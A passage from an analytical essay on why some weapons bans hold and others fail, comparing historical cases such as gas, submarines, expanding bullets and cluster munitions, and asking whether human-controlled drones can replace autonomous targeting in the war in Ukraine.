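Production fell as well. More than 50 countries have made anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped, including Egypt, Israel and Nepal, which do not belong to the treaty. ICBL-CMC took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again in 2022. Of the 12 countries on the list in 2025, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing mines. China was also on the list, but ICBL-CMC knew of no active production there.

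Open trade in anti-personnel mines between governments had largely ended by the mid-1990s. The United States stopped exporting them in October 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign deserves more of the credit than the treaty does. Some states may also have stopped buying or building mines because they had full stockpiles and no war in prospect.

This restraint is weakest among the states that expect to fight. India began replacing an old mine with 700,000 of a new type in 2021, and a South Korean company plans to mass-produce an artillery-delivered mine around 2030. Russia said in 2004 that it was spending the equivalent of about $116 million on new munitions, including alternatives to anti-personnel mines, but it later developed the POM-3, a mine that explodes when it senses footsteps. Its designers claimed that it could tell soldiers from civilians by the way they walk. Russian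 forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

### Success without the great powers

Most of the world's governments have joined the mine ban, but the great powers have mostly stayed out. The ban has 162 members after the five withdrawals. Within NATO, 26 of the 32 allies now belong, down from 31. The 35 or so countries outside the ban include most of those with large armies and hostile neighbours.

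Compliance has been good in peacetime. Members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines by late 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), and very few member governments have faced credible accusations of laying new ones. Thailand accused Cambodia of doing so along their disputed border in July 2025. Cambodia said the mines were old, but a British expert who examined images of them thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Ukraine's violation is the clearest, and its case is the most important test because no other member has had to fight a great power for its survival.

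Casualty figures are a poor guide to compliance, because they include old mines, unexploded shells and the home-made mines of armed groups that the treaty does not bind. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose to 6,929 in 2025. About half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), according to ABC News, and neither country belongs to the treaty. Many of the Syrian victims were people returning home after the war. The rise in casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines is more worrying, as these tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

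The ban has had a large effect, which is the strongest point in favour of the normative explanation. Finland would not have destroyed a million mines that its army wanted if nobody had campaigned against them. Downs and his colleagues would call this a deep treaty and would not be surprised that it has had more trouble with withdrawals than shallower ones. The ban has affected the great powers much less. The United States gave up persistent mines and for some years confined the rest to Korea, and China may have stopped making mines. But Russia, the only one of the three to fight a long land war against a strong army since 1997, has laid mines in great numbers.

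## Other attempted bans and rival explanations

People who argue about weapons bans usually cite gas, germs, blinding lasers and mines, but governments at least agreed on a treaty for all four. A fairer test includes weapons that governments tried to restrict and then used freely, such as bombers and submarines. Expanding bullets and cluster munitions are also useful cases, because armies have mostly obeyed the ban on the bullets while the great powers have refused to join the ban on cluster munitions.

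### Bombing from the air

In 1899 the delegates at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected engineers to build a steerable balloon. By 1907 there were airships and aeroplanes, and too few governments ratified a renewal of the ban for it to matter. The delegates agreed instead that armies should not bombard undefended towns "by whatever means". Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, in its war with the Ottoman Empire. This fits the substitution explanation well. Governments banned the use of balloons that could hardly hit anything, but declined to ban the use of aircraft, which seemed likely to reach cities beyond the range of any gun.

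In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Other governments rejected the plan, partly because they worried that civil aircraft could do the same job.

At the time, nobody knew how much bombers could achieve. German airships and aeroplanes made 78 raids on Britain in the First World War and killed about 1,400 people, according to Scharre and Lamberth, while some 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles died. But the raids terrified Londoners. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did twenty times more harm to morale than to buildings and factories. A state can therefore refuse to give up a weapon because of what it hopes the weapon will do.

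When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the city was defended. Poland managed only one air raid on Germany. Against Britain, which could hit back, Hitler told his air force to attack military targets and reserved any decision on "terror attacks" for himself. This restraint lasted until German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940. Bombers were about as useful in both campaigns, and bombing cities carried about the same stigma, so fear of retaliation explains the difference better than substitutes or stigma do.

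James Morrow's ranking of how well states obey the laws of war seems to contradict this history. According to *Resistance is Not Futile*, aerial bombing came second in the ranking, after chemical and biological weapons. The rules on bombing may have forbidden so little that they were easy to obey.

### Submarines

Under the old law of the sea, a warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, but it had to give a warning and get the crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine could hardly do either, because it had no room to take the crew aboard, and once it surfaced to give a warning, a merchant ship could ram it or sink it with a single gun. Obeying the law would have made submarines almost useless against trade, even though the law did not ban them.

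When Russia proposed a ban on submarines at The Hague in 1899, few people foresaw that they would be used for more than coastal defense. Many delegates thought submarines would mainly help countries that could not afford large navies defend their coasts, and they voted the proposal down.

Germany at first obeyed the old rules in the First World War. Britain began a blockade with its surface fleet in November 1914. Germany's surface fleet was too weak to blockade Britain, so submarines were its only way to cut off British trade. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States asked both sides to return to the old rules. Germany accepted, but Britain refused and pointed out that submarines could not follow those rules in practice. Scharre and Lamberth note that Britain was partly responsible for this,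 because it had armed its merchant ships. It assured the Americans that these ships would fire only if fired upon, but told their captains to shoot at any submarine clearly pursuing them.

American anger restrained Germany for a time. After the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*, which killed 128 Americans, and of another ship, Germany told its submarine captains in August 1915 not to sink passenger ships without warning. Its attacks on merchant ships then rose and fell until January 1917, when it gave up all restraint in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States declared war in April. In the inequality p × d + s > v, the political consequences (s) had been serious enough to limit German attacks for well over a year, even though Germany had no substitute for the submarine. By January 1917, Germany had decided that the submarine's value (v) outweighed those consequences.

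After the First World War, Britain, whose surface fleet could still blockade an enemy, proposed abolishing submarines. France and other countries refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 merely repeated the old rules. Hitler ordered his navy to follow them when war broke out in 1939, but began to relax the order within weeks. The United States, which had protested in 1915 that submarine attacks on trade violated "fairness, reason, justice, and humanity", ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

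Substitutes explain both why Britain wanted to ban submarines and why weaker navies refused. Stigma explains Germany's hesitation in 1915 and 1916, but it did not stop any major navy that thought submarines could help it win.

### Expanding bullets

Britain said it needed expanding bullets but later gave them up and has kept to that decision. This case is the best historical candidate for a counterexample to the strict substitution explanation.

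In the late nineteenth century armies adopted smaller, faster bullets with a hard metal jacket. These penetrated deeply but often failed to knock a man down, and British veterans of an 1895 campaign on India's frontier complained that they did not stop a charging enemy. The next year the Indian army's arsenal at Dum Dum developed a hollow-nosed bullet that expanded in the body, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. Press reports of the wounds it caused in colonial wars led to an outcry. *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth) attributes the 1899 ban largely to this "media spectacle". The other governments also gave up little by accepting the ban, because Britain was the only country using the bullets. Only Britain and the United States voted against it.

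The British delegate, Major General Sir John Ardagh, said that a "civilised" soldier would lie down when shot and wait for a stretcher, whereas a "fanatical barbarian" would keep running and might cut off your head. But the ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars between its members, so Britain could have joined and still used them in its colonies. Ardagh was mainly worried about a war in Europe, and later wrote that he would have accepted the ban if he had been sure that the ordinary British bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". Britain was already making another expanding bullet, the Mark IV, at Woolwich, and a minister told Parliament on 10 July 1899 that the army had sent some to South Africa (Hansard).

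Britain then seems to have avoided using expanding bullets in the Boer War, which began that October, before it had joined the ban. *Over a Century of Service*, a history of the British .303 bullet, reports that in July 1899 the government restricted the troops in South Africa to the older Mark II. A minister told Parliament in October that the troops had used no hollow-pointed bullets (Hansard). Nobody knows for certain whether either side fired expanding bullets. The government may have been worried about public opinion, the Boers replying in kind or the new ammunition itself.

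Britain joined the ban on 30 August 1907 (UK government, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). The new Liberal government wanted to be seen as supporting arms control, but its military delegates advised joining only if every country did, because they feared facing an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency". This is good evidence for the normative explanation, because it suggests that politicians gave up something their officers still valued, partly for reputation.

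Still, Britain had other bullets that were probably adequate. At the 1899 conference, a Dutch delegate said his country's colonial troops were satisfied with fully jacketed bullets, which could reach enemies behind stockades or in the jungle. Officially, British troops fought the whole Boer War with such bullets. Surgeons at the time also pointed out that any fast bullet could cause terrible wounds at short range.

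Pointed bullets were a better substitute. France adopted one in 1899, Germany in 1905 and Britain in 1911. Armies wanted them because they flew better, but they could also tumble inside the body and tear it badly. 1914-1918-online says they "circumvented" the whole issue. Britain adopted its pointed bullet four years after joining the ban, so this substitute cannot explain its decision to join unless officials were already counting on it. They may have been, as the German bullet had been in service for two years when Britain joined.

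The case does not refute the strict version. British officers wanted expanding bullets but could manage without them, and the treaty did not protect the colonial enemies against whom Britain said it most needed the bullets.

The ban still seems to have deprived armies of a useful weapon. Police forces and hunters prefer expanding bullets because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through it and hit a bystander. Yet armies have mostly done without them, and Coupland and Loye, writing in the Red Cross's journal, knew of no proven violation. Stigma probably helps to explain this. According to *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* (Abbenhuis, 2026), people still used "dum-dum" to condemn an enemy long after the conference, even though many police officers carried similar bullets. In September 1914 a British MP urged the government to deny to neutral countries Germany's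 claim that British troops were using dum-dums (Hansard, 1914).

The United States has never joined the ban on expanding bullets. Its forces have used them in hostage rescues and counterterrorism, where incapacitating a person immediately matters most and ordinary bullets are the poorest substitute.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over large targets such as airfields. In many common types, 5 to 15 per cent of the bomblets fail to explode and can kill people for years, much as mines do. In the Kosovo war, the United States and Britain dropped about 2,000 cluster bombs containing some 380,000 bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth calculate that even a failure rate of 5 per cent would have left nearly 20,000 unexploded. In 2008, 94 countries signed a treaty banning these weapons, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

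The countries that negotiated the ban made sure they could keep some advanced weapons that work in a similar way. The treaty permits a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia, for instance, got the definition to exclude an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bomblets. Like the laser protocol, the treaty banned the old weapon but allowed a modern substitute.

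The United States looked for substitutes of its own. In June 2008, a few weeks after other governments had agreed the treaty's text, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The Army developed a rocket warhead that sprays metal fragments and leaves no bomblets behind, but it had no comparable replacement ready for its artillery shells. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the deadline and let commanders use the old stock until it had enough replacements. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running out of ordinary ones.

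Stigma probably explains why the United States started looking for alternatives, since its 2008 policy came so soon after the treaty. A lack of substitutes better explains why it did not give up the weapon completely. It kept the shells it could not replace and sent them to Ukraine when the usual alternative ran short.

The treaty has worked better among its members. None had used cluster munitions by 2022, and 29 countries had destroyed their stocks. But Lithuania left in March 2025, and a few months later it gave notice that it would also leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

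### Retaliation and inspection

Fear of retaliation explains much of how states behave once a war has started. It helps explain why neither side used gas in Europe in the Second World War, and why Germany treated British cities more carefully than Polish ones. It can restrain states even without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one. Restraint at sea failed partly because Germany had little more to fear from retaliation there. The British blockade had already stopped much of its seaborne trade, so British submarines could have done little further damage.

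Fear of retaliation is less useful for explaining why states accept bans in peacetime. Nixon renounced germ weapons without any promise from Moscow, and the United States dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers mainly because of a campaign for the ban. Fear of retaliation can also fail when leaders most need it, as it did after the accidental bombing of London.

Inspection raises p, the chance that rivals comply with a ban. But an inspector who can see enough to catch a cheat may also see other military secrets. In the talks that led to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, the Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspection. The United States objected because inspectors would also have gained access to its non-nuclear equipment. It argued that a nuclear installation would be too large to hide easily, and the two sides agreed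 to rely on their own observation.

We would therefore expect bans to be easiest when states can detect violations from a distance, and hardest when a forbidden weapon looks like something lawful. The Soviet germ programme fits this best, because a plant that can make anthrax may look much like one that makes vaccines. Bombing and submarine warfare do not fit, since everyone could see the ruined cities and sunken ships. Nor does the ban on expanding bullets, which has held without inspectors. Inspection probably matters more for bans on owning a weapon than for bans on using one, because use in war is usually hard to hide.

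### Clear lines and the number of states

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can keep to a limit without negotiating it if the limit is simple and obvious. "No gas" is such a limit, because allowing some would leave open how much, where and against whom. Scharre and Lamberth use this idea to explain why Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not gas them. Leaders could keep gas locked in depots, but bombers were already attacking factories and ports near cities, so a lost crew could break a rule against bombing cities by accident. This explains the contrast better than substitutes do, since city bombing also achieved much less than its supporters had promised.

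But governments decide how clear to make a rule, and they tend to avoid a simple ban on a weapon they want. "No submarines" and "no bombers" would have been as clear as "no gas". Russia and Britain each proposed banning submarines, and the United States proposed banning bombers, but other governments refused. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on aircraft and submarines might have succeeded where partial rules failed. States might have complied with such bans, but the more basic problem was that they would not adopt them. So a clear line probably helps a ban survive in war, but states can often agree on one only because the weapon does not matter much to them.

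A clear rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. The 1899 ban prohibits bullets based on how they are built, so a soldier can check a cartridge by looking at it, but this left armies free to adopt pointed bullets that wounded just as badly. The United States had proposed a general ban on bullets that cause needless injury, but other delegations replied that nobody could say exactly what counted as needless.

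The number of states involved matters because each extra one can refuse or cheat, but it explains little about the eight cases considered here. Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of their fleets for 14 years until Japan let it expire. The Soviet-American ban of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles lasted three decades but came under strain partly because it did not bind China. In the eight cases, a handful of naval powers could not agree to abolish the submarine, while most of the 26 countries at The Hague accepted the ban on expanding bullets. The number of states matters more for mines, which almost any country can make.

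### Comparing the eight cases

The table describes the leading military powers of the time, including Britain and Germany in the earlier cases.

| Case | Substitute held | Stigma | Risk of retaliation in kind | Ease of detecting a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes, against troops with masks | High | High in the Second World War, lower since | Stocks hard, use easier | Mostly held, though Russia appears to have broken it in Ukraine |
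| Biological weapons | Mostly | High | Medium | Hard | United States obeyed, Soviet Union cheated |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines | In part | Medium | Low | Stocks hard, use easier | No great power joined |
| Bombing of cities | No | High until 1940 | High for Britain and Germany | Easy | Failed |
| Submarine attacks on trade | Britain yes, Germany no | High | Low for Germany | Easy | Failed |
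| Expanding bullets | Mostly | High | Medium | Easy | Mostly held, though the United States never joined |
| Cluster munitions | In part | Medium | Medium | Stocks hard, use easier | No great power joined |

The first column is based, where possible, on what officials said before they decided. The evidence is best for gas and germs, because British advisers in 1944 and American advisers in 1969 wrote down what they thought could replace these weapons. It is much thinner for expanding bullets, where someone who trusted the veterans of 1895 more than the Dutch delegate could reasonably write "No".

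Stigma is high where governments denied using the weapon, made excuses for it or promised not to use it, and medium where some openly defended keeping it. Submarine attacks on trade are hard to rate because governments condemned them fiercely but also announced them publicly. The risk of retaliation depends on whether the likely enemy could do similar harm in return. Ease of detection is how much outsiders could learn without inspectors. The last column measures what the leading powers did, so a treaty with many small members can still rank as a failure.

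Substitutes match the outcomes better than anything else in the table. If gas, blinding lasers and expanding bullets are counted as the three successes, all three are among the four weapons for which the great powers had at least a mostly adequate substitute. Only four of the 56 ways to pick three cases out of eight fall entirely within that group, so if substitutes made no difference, a match this good would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence, but it depends on the doubtful judgement that expanding bullets had an adequate substitute in the 1890s. If they did not, only two of the three successes would have had one, and a match at least that good would happen by chance 16 times in 56, or about 29 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence.

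Even the 7 per cent figure overstates the support for the substitution explanation, because it treats the cases as independent. Campaigners against blinding lasers drew on the existing stigma against gas, and many of the groups that won the mine ban later campaigned against cluster munitions. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to find a substitute wherever a ban held.

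The choice of cases is also a problem because, as Downs and his colleagues warned, governments choose which treaties to negotiate. Most weapons they value highly therefore never appear in a list of attempted bans. If those weapons were included, the link between military value and failure might look stronger. The eight cases give good reason to expect trouble for a ban on a weapon that great powers cannot replace, but they are too few to show that such a ban is impossible.

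## Whether human-controlled weapons can replace autonomous targeting

Using the substitution explanation to make predictions about autonomous targeting requires specifying what the software is for and whether a weapon under human control could do the same job. The answer differs widely between tasks. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time to approve each shot. But pilots using ordinary drones kill soldiers in trenches every day.

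Most of the performance figures from Ukraine are for "lock-on" guidance, in which a pilot picks a target and software then steers the drone into it. A ban on autonomous targeting could allow lock-on guidance, since a person chooses the target, and it is often the best substitute for a drone that picks its own targets. Its success rate is therefore poor evidence of what an army would lose if a person had to choose every target.

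### Shooting down incoming missiles

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at very short range. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky and its computer measures the speed and course of each object. If an object meets criteria the crew set beforehand, such as high speed towards the ship, the gun aims and fires. A person switches this mode on and can switch it off, but does not choose each target.

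A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so a sailor who needed ten seconds to read a screen and press a button would be too late. Human-controlled defences have to act earlier, when officers have time to approve a longer-range interceptor for each incoming missile, jam the missile's guidance or launch decoys. That may work against one or two missiles that radar detects far away. It is much less reliable against a large salvo, or a missile that appears late over the horizon, and the ship may be lost if the defence fails.

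Automatic defences also misidentify targets. In 2003 the software of American Patriot batteries classified a British and an American aircraft as missiles, and the batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. Armed forces kept the automatic modes anyway, which suggests that they see no adequate replacement.

Attack drones are slower than most missiles, so a person has more time to act. Ukraine began using human-piloted interceptor drones in August 2025. Varenikova (2026) reports that since November 2025, Ukrainian interceptors have also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at cities. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to shoot down (Meduza, *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks*, 2026).

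Ukraine was destroying 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones in late September (Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). By 6 December, its commander-in-chief put the figure at 80 per cent (Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Neither figure separates automated interceptions from piloted ones, so autonomy may have contributed little. Human-controlled defences can also run short of missiles. All the missiles that work well against these drones are imported, according to Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, and President Zelenskyy says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

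### Finishing an attack when the radio link fails

A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how both armies try to break that radio link with jammers. Russian jammers around valuable vehicles typically reach 200 to 300 metres, so a piloted drone often loses contact just before it reaches its target.

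Lock-on guidance gets around jamming by taking over while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. The pilot places a cursor on a truck and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another controls the motors, and the drone needs no further signal. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics extended the range of its lock-on module from 400 to 2,000 metres by summer 2025 and had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year, according to the New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

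The best-known performance figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Soldiers and manufacturers estimated that guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that needed eight or nine drones to hit a target could then hit it with one or two. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its guidance module costs $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500, eight cost $4,000, while two with $100 modules cost $1,200.

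These figures are from interviews in or before early 2025, some with people who sell the technology. The American-made Bumblebee drone's direct-hit rate of "over 70%" is also a manufacturer's claim, which DroneXL (2026) traced to a sales pamphlet. A hit may mean only that the drone landed close enough to do some damage. Skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so part of the gain comes from letting poorly trained soldiers perform like skilled pilots. Better training could provide some of the same benefit, though slowly.

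Still, some strikes seem to depend on targeting software. In one attack the New York Times describes, jammers stopped two piloted drones, then a Bumblebee drone hit the building despite losing its signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says his crew could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without the software.

An army can also keep a person in control all the way to the target by replacing the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread that carries the pilot's commands out and a clear picture back. Jammers have no effect on this link. The Atlantic Council puts the drone's range at more than 30 kilometres, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres.

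Ukraine's army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received over 92 per cent as many again (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026)). Purchases on that scale suggest that these human-controlled drones work as a substitute for autonomous targeting. But the cable limits their range, fibre prices have risen two- to sixfold, and someone has to fly each drone until it hits.

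### Hunting radars and vehicles over a wide area

Israel's Harpy, a drone that dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the type of signal, but not the particular radar. Air-defence radars have distinctive signals and few civilian lookalikes, so they are among the easier targets for a machine to identify.

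The human-controlled alternative is to find the radar first and then fire at its position. Shield AI, an American drone manufacturer, told CSIS that in a 2024 trial Ukrainian forces flew one of its surveillance drones 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. This method needs two systems and a working link between them. It also takes longer, so a radar crew may escape by switching off and driving away.

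Vehicles are harder to identify. Ukraine hunts Russian supply trucks with the Hornet, a drone made by an American company. NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026) describes strikes in which the operator watches the video, confirms that a vehicle is military and places a cursor on it. Software then guides the drone to the vehicle, even if the driver swerves. However, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can also select a target independently once it is in Russian-held territory, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana.

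Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and their range exceeds 200 kilometres, a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports an estimated price below €5,000. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (RSIS, 2026) reports that analysts confirmed 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. Most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", but nobody has published how often the software, rather than the operator, picked the vehicle. These figures therefore can't show what autonomous targeting adds to lock-on.

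Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. An analyst cited by the newsletter Events in Ukraine estimated that drones hit at most 1 to 5 per cent of the vehicles on key roads. RSIS links the campaign to Russia's net loss of territory that May, though Russia's offensive had already slowed for several months as the strikes increased.

Keeping an operator involved requires a communications link that works far behind the front. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, argues that this is why Russia is moving towards full autonomy. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of radio relays, Russia can hit only targets whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that recognises targets itself could attack moving vehicles. The study suggests that launching enough drones could offset an error rate of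 25 per cent. That may be true of the military effect, but more drones would also hit more wrong targets.

Russia tried the human-controlled alternative first. It put radios in its long-range drones that pass signals from one drone to the next. In October, Moroziuk (2026) reported in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that this "mesh" network let Russia strike Kyiv precisely and was very hard to counter. By early December, jamming over Kyiv had restricted the drones so much that they were selecting targets with their on-board systems (NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026)). According to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, a jammed drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target while its fuel lasts, and another program makes it strike wherever it is.

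This is good evidence that a human-controlled substitute can lose its value within weeks, but weaker evidence that autonomous targeting is militarily effective, since a drone that hits a random building in Kyiv achieves little against Ukraine's army. The danger to civilians is clearer. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen the target itself (LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026)).

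### Directing many drones with few operators

An attack drone often needs two people, a pilot and a navigator. In a swarm, an operator marks an area or a group of targets, and software shares the drones' camera data, assigns their targets and determines when they strike. Ukraine wants swarms because Russia has far more soldiers. CSIS found only small experiments with them in early 2025. In an attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, Ukraine used dozens of ground robots and drones without infantry, but people controlled all the machines remotely.

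Much of the work of operating a drone is flying it, which software can do without choosing any targets. NV estimates that one two-person Hornet crew achieved as many successful strikes in a day as a well-known drone brigade had in a month the previous winter. The crew's commander also credited better tactics, experience and intelligence. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day, so an army can also add operators faster than before.

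Suppose thirty drones each find one target during an hour's flight, and an operator needs two minutes to check and approve each target. If the targets appear at even intervals, one operator can check them all. But if ten drones find targets in the same minute, the operator won't get to the last one for 18 minutes, and a truck could be far away by then. Ten operators would remove the delay, but most of them would be idle for the rest of the hour. An army that insists on human choice therefore needs enough operators for the busiest minute and a reliable link to every drone.

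### Attacking people identified by sensors

Software that recognises trucks can also learn to recognise people. Varenikova reports that some Ukrainian systems can single out enemy soldiers, and the Bumblebee's manufacturer advertises that the drone highlights foot soldiers before the pilot spots them. A fully autonomous version would attack anyone in an assigned area whose shape, heat or movement matched its model of a soldier.

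Human-controlled weapons already cause most casualties. Drones cause 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the front-line zone, according to the American think tank CFR, and the New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control caused most battlefield wounds. Soldiers usually fight close enough to the front for fibre-optic drones to reach them, and artillery can hit them in trenches without a video link.

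For an army, the main drawbacks of keeping a person involved are the extra labour and time. The US Army accepted them when it replaced some of its mines with Spider, which lets a soldier decide whether to detonate. But a person can notice that a soldier is surrendering or wounded, or that a man carrying a long object is a farmer. Software may get better at this, but a heat sensor alone cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

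### Ranking the tasks

The table estimates how much military value autonomous targeting adds to the rest of the arsenal, compared with having a person choose every target while software may still steer the weapon. The ratings are judgements, and the rows run roughly from most to least valuable under the conditions in Ukraine in late 2026.

| Task | Links work, enough crews | Heavy jamming | Too few crews | Enemy automates first |
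|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles | High | High | High | Very high |
| Hunting over a wide area | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Directing many drones | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Attacking people | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Finishing an attack after lock-on | None | None | None | None |

Jamming is the main reason it becomes more valuable for weapons to hunt for targets on their own, because operators cannot confirm targets they cannot see. Fibre-optic cable reduces this problem near the front. The second most important reason is that autonomy helps control many drones when crews are scarce. If an enemy automates first, its attacks may also arrive faster and in greater numbers, which would make defending against drones more like defending against missiles. But in the inequality p × d + s > v, that threat also raises d, the harm a state would avoid if its rivals gave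 the weapon up, so it does not necessarily make a ban less attractive.

The last row depends on how a ban defines autonomous targeting. If the ban also prohibited lock-on, armies would lose the guidance that several Ukrainian sources credit with most of their recent success. That loss would be high under heavy jamming, perhaps second only to the loss of automatic missile defence.

### What the great powers could use instead

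The United States, China and Russia all have ships with automatic guns to defend against missiles, and none has a human-controlled replacement that works in the last seconds before impact. A ban that covered these guns would leave all three without a weapon they need.

The great powers differ more in their ability to keep people in control of distant drones. The United States has Starlink, SpaceX's large satellite network, while China is still building its own networks and Russia has nothing comparable. This is the clearest case of one great power holding a substitute that another lacks. Russia also wants to hit moving targets far behind the front in its current war, so it probably has the most to lose today from a ban on autonomous hunting.

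Russia and China are better placed to field fibre-optic drones. In August 2025 Ukraine's then commander-in-chief said that Russia led in both the number and range of these drones, and Euromaidan Press (2025) pointed to Russia's close ties with China, the world's leading producer. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Russia also had its own cable plant at Saransk, whereas Ukraine depended on Chinese imports. But the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, far more than the length of the longest reported cable, so fibre-optic drones would be of little use to anyone attacking across it.

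In a war over Taiwan, the United States might lose more from a ban than either rival. Its forces would fight far from home, outnumbered by Chinese ships, aircraft and missiles, and China would try to jam or destroy the satellites that link operators to their drones. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to offset China's advantage in numbers. China could replace some autonomy with more operators and with missiles fired from its own coast, though American jamming would give it reasons to automate too.

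Any technical lead may be short. Russian guidance systems now run on small computers that cost about $100 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). The comparison also rests on inferences from geography, equipment and one war. The best evidence would be a planning document in which officials recorded what they thought could replace autonomous targeting, as American officials did for germ weapons in their 1969 review. No such document seems to be public.

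### Early estimates of a weapon's value

Governments may misjudge whether human-controlled weapons can replace autonomous targeting, because early estimates of new weapons are often wrong. In 1899 few people foresaw that submarines would do more than defend coasts, and a generation later Trenchard greatly overestimated what bombing could achieve.

Opinions about AI drones have changed much faster. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disappointed by how easily jammers stopped its weapons. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jajcay was right at the time, but that AI guidance largely solved the problem within about a year. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War thought that such drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, but the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia the following July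 did not need one.

Other estimates were too high. Ukraine expected a great deal from the American Switchblade, a small attack drone, but it cost many times more than a Hornet and was used only occasionally. Even cheap, successful drones can lose their value quickly. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska said in December 2026 that light mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, could no longer disrupt supplies. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, published in June, Valle (2026) thought full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for armies. If so, it would be a poor reason to resist a ban.

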